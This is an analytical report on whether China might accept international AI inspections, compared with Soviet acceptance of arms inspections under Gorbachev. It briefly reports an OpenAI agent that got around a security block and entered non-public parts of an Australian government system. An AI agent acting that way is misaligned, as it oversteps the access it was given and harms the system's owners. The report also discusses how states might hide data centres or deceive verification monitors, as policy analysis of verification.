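# Could China come to accept AI inspections, as the Soviet Union accepted arms inspections under Gorbachev?

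## What an AI inspection is, and what would count as a turn

An AI inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to a place where people build or run artificial intelligence, to check that the host country is keeping an agreement. Most of these places are data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that supply the computing power (compute) AI models need. No treaty yet provides for such visits. Researchers propose them mainly for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) in the United States and China, the two leading developers. Each government has reason to fear that the other would secretly break any limits they agreed on.

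The idea of AI inspections comes from arms control. For decades the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its military sites. That changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, and by 1988 the Soviet Union was admitting American inspectors to missile bases and a missile factory. Whether China could make a similar turn on AI depends first on what would count as one.

### Four terms from arms control

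Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The best-known working example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material into bombs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes how the agency combines visits to declared plants with cameras, tests for traces of nuclear material, satellite images and a running account of the material. Together, these methods exposed undeclared enrichment in Iran and discrepancies in what North Korea had declared.

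National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to check on others without entering their territory. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, relied on them. Dewey (1987) points out in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the negotiators limited launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count launchers, while only an inspector could count the warheads on them.

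An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on a state's territory to check compliance. The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, provided for many such visits. Thomas Halsted's January 1988 article *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* lists initial visits to missile bases, further visits to watch missiles being destroyed, and teams that each country would station permanently at the other's factories.

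A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection that one party demands of another, whether or not the site has been declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives its members the right to demand one. Halsted, a former American arms control official, gives a reason to doubt how much such inspections achieve. A challenge starts from a suspicion, so if the inspectors find nothing, the government that demanded the inspection may conclude that the other side has hidden the evidence, and trust it less than before.

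### What Moscow refused before 1985

Soviet diplomats proposed inspection themselves in 1928, and after the Second World War they offered to let inspectors go anywhere once states had scrapped their weapons. They refused to allow inspectors on Soviet military sites while the weapons were still there, on the ground that this would be espionage. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each side could photograph the other from the air. According to *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a history by two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, Moscow declined because the pictures would help the United States, then far ahead in atomic weapons, to aim a first strike. In 1962 the American ambassador reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was "obsessed" with the idea that inspectors wanted to locate his missiles (State Department, *Editorial Note*).

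A year later Khrushchev withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections to police a ban on nuclear tests. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, describes assuring him that Washington did not intend to spy. Khrushchev replied that this reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. The governments settled for a ban that needed no inspectors, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground.

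Kokeyev and Androsov later wrote that this caution was understandable while the Soviet Union was the weaker power, but outdated once it had caught up around 1970. They served a government that had just abandoned the old policy, so we would expect them to judge it harshly. Still, their account of its motives matches what the Americans heard at the time.

### What AI inspectors would examine

The inspectors' simplest job would be to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody could secretly move chips to a building the agreement doesn't cover. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start on this immediately if they let the inspectors in.

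Inspectors who knew where the chips were would still know little about their use, so they would also want records of training runs. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and an agreement might cap its size, measured in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under the method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a log of its chips' work. Inspectors re-run samples of that work on a computer both sides trust, to check that the log is accurate. They then add up the unexplained chip-hours and work out whether these would be enough for a forbidden run. The trusted computer does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

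Some rules would concern the models themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a rule that, before releasing a new model widely, developers must test how far it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. An inspector would have to know that the model being tested is the one the company uses, and the company would want to show this without handing over the model, its most valuable secret. Some chips can already seal off a computation so that only code both sides have approved will run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips would withstand attacks by a determined state, and add that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

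The hardest task is finding undeclared sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a hidden data centre must be to pass for an ordinary building. They measure size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site of 10,000 units draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, so satellite images reliably reveal it. At 1,000 units the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the site fits into a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying, they think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 units cannot be ruled out. Most proposals therefore add whistleblowers, staff interviews and challenge inspections.

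### Why satellites fall short, and what entry can replace

Satellites worked well for SALT because they could photograph the launchers that the treaty limited. With AI, what a satellite can photograph is not what a treaty would limit. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), shows that analysts can identify a data centre's halls, cooling towers, electricity substations and backup generators from above. Images can also expose a false announcement. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, declared its steel structures complete, although a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. But no image shows the chips indoors, and FAS finds the method better suited to tracking construction than to tracking what a finished site does.

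*Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, covers a complex in Inner Mongolia, China, with an estimated computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch's analysts infer that buildings are running from pictures showing the coloured blur of turning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. They can only estimate the number and type of chips, and they can't tell from the pictures what the chips are computing.

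That last gap matters most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty between the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger can perform 1.6 × 10^20 low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, the site would reach the limit in 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours. Some other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which the site would take about 145 days to reach at the same speed. In either case, an analyst would struggle to tell from photographs whether the chips were doing a prohibited training run or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart think this is difficult even with measurements of a site's power consumption, if the operator wants to deceive.

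Engineers are working on security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that record power use, which would settle such questions without anyone entering the site, or with very little intrusion. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round most of these until the research has advanced a good deal. Inspectors on site can make up for some of this. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection is fast enough to send out text answers but too slow for many groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could check that arrangement without seeing any of the company's code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the available methods, rates physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a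 lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

So the less the technology can do, the more foreigners a government has to admit, and the more Khrushchev's objection applies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, therefore calls for early work on ways to check hardware that would protect a host's secrets even from inspectors who have access to it. He concludes that with such preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. His conclusion is about the technical difficulties, not whether a government would agree to admit inspectors.

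### Seven levels of access

Governments can go a long way towards openness without admitting foreign inspectors, so this report uses a scale from 0, no exchange at all, to 6, challenge inspection. Some of the middle steps already have detailed proposals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with companies notifying their government of large training runs and with a registry of advanced chips. He then describes a remote check in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips and treats a late answer as a sign that a chip may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

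| Level | What the state accepts | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No exchange | Foreign analysts estimate the chips at Horinger from satellite images |
| 1 | Talks | Officials discuss the risks of frontier AI at a summit |
| 2 | Incident alerts | One government warns another that a model has escaped its developer's control |
| 3 | Declarations and data exchange | Each side announces large training runs and shares a chip registry |
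| 4 | Checks without entry (third-party tests, cryptographic proofs, tamper-evident records) | Chips answer coded challenges from a foreign auditor |
| 5 | Routine visits to declared sites | Inspectors count chips and maintain cameras at a listed data centre |
| 6 | Challenge inspection | Inspectors demand entry to an unlisted warehouse after a whistleblower's report |

National technical means belong at level 0 because they require nothing of the country being observed. The scale measures how far a state opens itself up, which is not quite the same as how much the other side learns. Good cryptographic checks at level 4, for example, might one day provide more assurance than a yearly visit at level 5. Physical access separates those two levels, so if foreign technicians have to come in to install or repair a device, the state has accepted level 5.

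### What would count as a turn

For China, the turn means accepting level 5 or 6 under a reciprocal agreement, in which foreign or international inspectors physically enter Chinese AI sites and Chinese or international inspectors enter American ones on equal terms. A tour for visiting scientists would not qualify, because the host chooses what to show and can cancel it. A one-sided arrangement like the one for nuclear material would not qualify either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's safeguards, but does not require this of the five recognised nuclear powers, including China.

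Talks do not count as a turn either. Moscow agreed in principle to on-site inspection of a test ban in June 1957, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, but would not say how many inspections it would allow. Negotiations opened in Geneva in October 1958, yet in July 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that he would not accept a single inspection. Soviet policy did not change until almost three decades after the agreement in principle. Inspections would probably need talks first, but governments can also negotiate indefinitely with no intention of letting inspectors in.

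This report first covers Moscow's reversal between 1985 and 1988, which shows what a real turn involved and how fast it could come. It then covers the level on the scale that Beijing has reached by December 2026. Next come the conditions that may have moved Moscow, including economic strain, a leader who could overrule objectors, scientists who argued for verification, and a new security doctrine, and how far China shares them. The comparison must also be checked against China's own record with foreign inspectors, in the nuclear and chemical fields and elsewhere, because that record may be a better guide to Beijing than anything that happened in Moscow forty years ago. The signals to watch for come last, since their importance depends on the earlier findings.

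## How Moscow reversed itself, 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev became General Secretary of the Communist Party, and so leader of the Soviet Union, on 11 March 1985. The first American inspectors arrived to count missiles at Soviet bases on 1 July 1988. The reversal took 40 months and was uneven.

| Date | Event | Months since Gorbachev took office | Months since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
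| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes office | 0 | |
| January 1986 | He proposes abolishing nuclear weapons and promises to accept on-site inspection | 10 | 10 |
| September 1986 | 35 states, including the Soviet Union, agree in Stockholm to inspections of military manoeuvres | 18 | 8 |
| October 1986 | Gorbachev and President Reagan meet in Reykjavik | 19 | 1 |
| December 1987 | They sign the INF Treaty | 33 | 14 |
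| July 1988 | The first INF inspections begin | 40 | 7 |

### The promise of January 1986

Arms talks resumed in Geneva the day after Gorbachev took office. The Soviet delegation had walked out of negotiations on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, as the first new American missiles reached Western Europe. Moscow agreed to return a year later, under Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988).

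Gorbachev's first big proposal came from the military. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace it to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff (the military high command). Akhromeyev had a few officers work on it in secret from the spring of 1985, and they had a draft by midsummer. He held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva that November, then sent a general to show it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev announced the plan, which would abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages by 2000. In the passage on verification that Kokeyev and Androsov quote, the Soviet government accepted on-site inspections alongside national technical means and offered to agree on "any other additional verification measures".

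The General Staff was strongly attached to secrecy, but the officers who drafted this offer for it thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a propaganda success. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops. Either way, the generals risked little by promising inspections in January 1986.

Many in Washington suspected as much, and in a memo published by the National Security Archive (2016), the head of the American arms control agency calls the plan "largely propaganda". Reagan took it more seriously, but his reply in February dealt only with intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, later argued that Gorbachev had trapped his own military by adopting its plan, since the generals could hardly oppose deep cuts they had proposed themselves. Grachev was a loyal witness, and the generals were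 resisting again by 1987. Still, a leader who means to keep a promise can make use of it even if officials made it for show.

### Stockholm: who overrode the military

The first test of the promise came in Stockholm, where 33 European states, the United States and Canada had been negotiating since January 1984 on how to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. NATO wanted advance notice of large manoeuvres and a right to inspect them.

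The promise changed little for months. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta 2021), a study of Soviet diplomacy in 1985 and 1986, finds that Gorbachev kept announcing initiatives after January but Soviet diplomacy did not profoundly change course. Kokeyev and Androsov, the two Soviet officials, remembered it differently, writing that after the January statement the problem of verification, seen in broad political terms, "no longer existed". The timing supports Hotta's account, since Soviet negotiators in Stockholm did not accept inspection until the end of August, more than seven months after the statement.

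In Hotta's account, three people brought Soviet actions into line with Soviet words. Gorbachev came to power with a vision of better foreign relations but no concrete plan. Eduard Shevardnadze, whom he made foreign minister in July 1985, had no diplomatic experience, so he drew on his colleagues' views and gave negotiators more room to act. The third was Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm. Together they stifled opposition from the military and the KGB, the Soviet security service. Hotta describes a quiet struggle between the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff, with much improvisation, rather than the smooth execution of a new doctrine.

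Hotta argues that the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was not the decisive impetus for the Stockholm agreement, and the sequence of events supports this. Gorbachev had promised inspections three months before the accident, and Shevardnadze had begun to loosen the negotiators' instructions even earlier. They still had to defeat the opposition at home, and the accident may have helped. The Soviet government's attempts to hide it discredited its secrecy, and Western delegates noticed the first signs of a Soviet turn in June, within about two months of the explosion.

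The breakthrough came when Akhromeyev himself travelled to Stockholm at the end of August and addressed the conference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, he was the first chief of the Soviet General Staff to visit a Western country. If Hotta is right, Akhromeyev was announcing a concession that the General Staff had resisted.

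He offered two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft and not over restricted military areas. NATO asked for five, in aircraft from neutral countries, because it feared that a host might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection. The delegates missed the deadline of 19 September and finished on the 21st, but dated the document the 19th.

### What the Soviet Union accepted in Stockholm

The terms are in the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), published by the OSCE, the security organisation that later grew out of these conferences. States had to announce exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days ahead, and invite observers if at least 17,000 troops took part. A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect any area between the Atlantic and the Urals. The host had to reply within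 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons for the request but could not delay the visit by doing so. Four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, from the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars.

A state could refuse an inspection only if it had already accepted three that year, or one that year from the same country. The rules took effect on 1 January 1987.

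That is challenge inspection, level 6 on this report's scale, and the Soviet Union accepted it before it accepted level 5, routine visits to declared sites. It could because the inspectors were looking for troops in open country, and hosts could keep them out of military installations, ships, vehicles and other sensitive points. The agreement was also politically binding rather than a treaty, and Moscow won its demand to use the host's aircraft. So a government may accept the levels out of order, agreeing to a demanding kind of inspection early if its most secret places stay closed.

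Americans who knew the Stockholm agreement well could not yet tell how much it meant. Their chief negotiator, Robert Barry, testified to Congress on 1 October 1986 that "mandatory inspection without right of refusal" was perhaps its most significant advance (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). But he complained that the Soviet side would not even identify the divisions taking part in an exercise, which Western countries had done routinely since 1975. The senator chairing the hearing doubted that Moscow would keep its word.

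Barry also mentioned that some NATO governments had been willing to consider a permanent East–West security forum, mainly because they thought it would make inspection easier for Moscow to accept. Moscow had earlier insisted on such a body, but in the end it accepted inspection without one, which suggests that the change came from within Moscow rather than from a Western concession. The Soviet military was not alone in disliking on-site inspection. Lundin recalls, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, that the military establishments of several countries strongly resisted it.

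### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty

The intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) talks mainly concerned the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could hit any city in Western Europe, and the American missiles that NATO had deployed in response. In 1981 Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which both sides would give up all such missiles.

At Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. They failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to the laboratory. But Gorbachev had accepted the core of the zero option. Akhromeyev went along with this only as part of a package that tied the missiles to long-range weapons and to limits on SDI.

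Moscow did not undo that package until the end of February 1987. On the 25th, Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, sent him a memorandum arguing that Reagan's presidency was running out and the American right was strong, so Moscow should sign a separate missile treaty soon if it wanted a larger one later. The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, agreed the next day. Fear of SDI had also faded by then, partly because Soviet physicists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe it would work.

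In the spring of 1987, Gorbachev was ready for a deeper system of verification than the Americans were, according to both Savranskaya and Blanton and the National Security Archive (2019), the Washington institute where they work. The two accounts differ on whether the Soviets proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" or accepted them. Savranskaya and Blanton credit the Soviet government with proposing them in late March, while the Archive says the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting the proposal.

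The American government now had to consider letting Soviet officers into its own factories. In September 1987, Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, admitted that the prospect was dividing the US intelligence community, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported. One plan under discussion included inspections at two hours' notice and teams of 100 inspectors living in the other country. Kokeyev and Androsov noted with some satisfaction that governments which had long demanded on-site inspection had begun to look for exceptions. The final treaty limited inspectors to listed sites.

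The hardest quarrel in Moscow was over the Oka, a new Soviet missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. At a meeting in April 1987, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, insisted on including it, and Gorbachev gave way. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had kept Marshal Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting, knowing that he objected. He joined them afterwards, and the next day's newspapers made it look as if he had been there throughout. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In late May a young West German flew a small plane unhindered through Soviet airspace and landed next to Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. The generals resisted until about a week before the signing.

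Moscow also allowed some visits voluntarily. In September 1987, according to Stars and Stripes (1987), it let American congressmen tour a radar station at Krasnoyarsk that the Reagan administration said violated an earlier treaty. The tour does not count as a turn under this report's definition, but it came three months before one that does.

### What the inspectors did

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Over the following years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

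Inspections began a month after the treaty took effect. During the first 60 days, known as the baseline stage, each side checked the other's declared inventory. According to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, American teams carried out 114 inspections, covering 129 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Of these, 79 were operating bases, and the rest included storage depots, repair shops, training centres and test ranges. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections of American sites. Together the two sides counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items that the treaty covered. Less than two years earlier, the Stockholm agreement had obliged Moscow to accept no more than three inspections a year.

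An American team travelled to six Soviet sites to check the declared measurements. It picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of support equipment at random from each group and measured them. Later teams used the results to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. Tamara McKenna, a US Coast Guard lieutenant who interpreted on 34 inspections, had expected stiff formality and was surprised at how far her hosts went to show that they were complying.

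In July 1988, American inspectors began permanent monitoring at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals, which assembled the SS-20 and had been closed to foreigners. Thirty Soviet inspectors did the same at a missile factory in Utah. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the inspectors in Utah examined every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile.

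Inspection rights under the INF Treaty lasted 13 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* (1988) puts the limit at 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years and fewer in each of the next ten. A team could wait up to 24 hours after landing to name a site, and the host then had nine hours to take the team there.

### Four explanations

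Historians broadly agree on this sequence but not on its causes. One school stresses economic decline. The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet economy had fallen so far behind that any leader would have found it very hard to avoid retreating from the arms race. If so, concessions should have saved money, and even conservatives who knew the figures should have accepted them. There is some evidence for both predictions. The General Staff itself drafted deep cuts, and Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) report in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a history by former American officials, that Gorbachev questioned spending so much on the military when the economy was in such trouble.

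But Moscow's first concession on inspection, the Stockholm agreement, saved no money. It cut no troops, and the host had to pay most of the cost of each inspection. Defenders of the economic explanation can answer that Moscow wanted talks on cutting armies in Europe and knew that it had to reach agreement at Stockholm first. The timing is harder for them to explain, because the economy had been slowing for years before 1985 and the leaders of those years refused to give way.

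Other scholars attribute the reversal to ideas and the people who spread them. Robert English traces a generation of Soviet intellectuals who came to see their country's future with the West, Jeffrey Checkel studies how experts' ideas reached policy, and Matthew Evangelista follows the contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. Reformers did write some of the decisive proposals, and in the summer of 1986 American scientists were already setting up seismic instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site. But the abolition plan came from the General Staff, and the reformers around Gorbachev later came to distrust it for that reason. Yakovlev based his memorandum more on the American political calendar than on any new theory of security. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had already found that nuclear weapons would make a Soviet advance across Europe impossible. That finding did not become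 official policy for more than a decade, so an idea could go unused for years until a leader wanted it.

Archie Brown, a British political scientist, attributes the reversal mainly to Gorbachev himself, including his power to choose his advisers. If Brown is right, we would expect a break soon after Gorbachev took office and decisions that went against powerful institutions, and both Stockholm and the Oka fit. But Moscow had agreed to resume missile talks before he came to power, and other people drew up his first plan. He also learned in office, for example from Margaret Thatcher, who explained to him in March 1987 why Soviet forces frightened Western Europeans. The Politburo had chosen him, so economic worry may have had some of its effect through that choice, and there is no way to test what another General Secretary would have done.

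The American explanation is that pressure changed Moscow's position. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the Senate in 1988 that "US persistence and Alliance solidarity were the main reasons" for success. The agency had helped negotiate the treaty the Senate was about to vote on, so it had reason to claim credit. Still, the final terms were close to Reagan's 1981 zero option, and Gorbachev described one of the new American missiles as "a gun pressed to our temple".

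If pressure were enough, however, it should have worked sooner. The agency's own paper records that the Soviet Union began building more than ten new SS-20 bases within a year of the 1983 walkout, the most in any year since 1977. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired. Pressure also cannot explain why Moscow offered more inspection in 1987 than Washington was willing to accept. It probably shaped the terms of the treaty more than the decision to open up to inspection.

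### Which conditions mattered

Four conditions inside the Soviet Union matter for the comparison with China: economic strain, generational change in the leadership, reformist advisers and a crisis of confidence. A single case cannot prove that any of them was necessary, though it can show which are hard to leave out of an explanation of the reversal.

The change of generation looks necessary, though age mattered less than having a new leader who could and would overrule the military and the KGB, and who put his own people in key posts. Gorbachev overruled the military on Stockholm and again on the Oka missile, and his three predecessors probably would not have made either decision.

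Reformist advisers probably brought the treaty forward, through Yakovlev's memorandum and the physicists' doubts about SDI. That may have mattered, because Reagan had less than two years left in office. But officials who were not reformers supplied important parts of the policy, and the advisers had not been able to change it on their own before 1985.

Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want fewer weapons, but it was clearly not enough by itself to make Moscow accept inspections, because earlier leaders had lived with it and refused them. Brooks and Wohlforth disagree with their critics about whether he would have acted without it.

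The crisis of confidence is in dispute for a different reason. Soviet leaders doubted their economy and, increasingly, the old ways of running the country, but they felt fairly safe from attack. Anatoly Chernyaev, soon to be Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev was taking a bold risk because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Bohlen and colleagues similarly argue that Moscow could give up the missiles because its long-range arsenal still deterred everyone. So the Soviet Union may have let inspectors in because it had lost faith in its system, or because it felt secure enough to do so. These explanations lead to very different expectations of how a confident government would act.

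## Where China stands on AI verification in December 2026

No Chinese leader has publicly promised to allow AI inspections, whereas Gorbachev promised on-site arms inspections ten months after he took office. By early December 2026 China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Beijing's statements about these agreements don't mention verification or inspection. The American accounts don't mention inspections either, so China has not had to turn down a public request for them, unlike Moscow, which refused such requests for decades.

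### The May summit in Beijing

The two governments had held AI talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither side proposed a way to verify the agreement. Formal talks on AI risks then lapsed for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China.

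President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would start a dialogue between their governments, but gave no details of its scope. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, poultry, soybeans and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of the AI agreement, ranking talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

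Beijing had its own reason to want talks. That spring the American developer Anthropic had given a small group of users access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of short expert commentaries, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. Later they worried that American firms would build such tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

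China could adopt all of those rules without admitting any inspectors. But fear of what the other side was building was also one of the motives for inspection in the 1980s, and a reciprocal agreement would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. No Chinese official has publicly made that argument.

### A wider forum

Beijing also wants to discuss AI in a setting where the United States is one country among many. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at Shanghai's annual AI conference, and Xi spoke about global governance in the city in July 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI among Global South countries and has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

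An international body could one day supply inspectors whom Beijing would find easier to accept than Americans, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. But Li's stated aim was to spread the technology and coordinate rules, and he did not propose that the organisation check what its members do. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, and he replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

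### Beijing's answer to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September, twelve days before Xi met Trump at the White House, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, because he believed a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

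Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Guo's remarks were not a refusal of verification. He was responding to a private businessman who had described China as a danger, and he did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did, or how either could check on the other. Trump had dismissed the idea of a slowdown the day before, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Lee, whom the Associated Press also interviewed, said that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to compute. No government has yet offered China a slowdown on equal terms, so nobody outside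 Beijing knows how it would respond.

### The first dialogue and the Washington summit

The AI dialogue promised in May began in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, held in the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, but said nothing about its content.

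Discussing AI in the trade talks helps because the teams already know each other and meet often. But it also leaves the subject to economic officials on both sides, who do not guard military secrets and could not open a sensitive site on their own authority. In Moscow, the decisive struggle over inspections was with the General Staff and the KGB. The Chinese accounts of the September talks give no sign that China's military and security services have had to take a position yet.

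According to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He said they should also work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control (*白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能*, 2026). Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

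Both governments then announced the same two results, a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November". China's State Council, its cabinet, wrote that they agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" from then on, but the Chinese text kept the term "AI". The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

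### An incident channel with no published rules

It is not clear whether the incident channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood it was already running. His comment appears in CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by China's state broadcaster. But in November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two countries were setting up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has publicly explained who would staff it, which incidents would call for a warning, or what the other side should do after receiving one.

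An incident in Australia shows why those rules matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting health data got around a security block and entered non-public parts of an Australian government system. According to CCTV, OpenAI noticed only when it reviewed the records in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. A hotline between governments could not have helped before August, because OpenAI did not know what had happened. The published texts also do not make clear whether such an incident would count.

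The most detailed Chinese discussion of these gaps is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by state media. In it, a person close to the Chinese negotiators explains that time was short in September, so the two sides would take up specific problems in November. The article proposes that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

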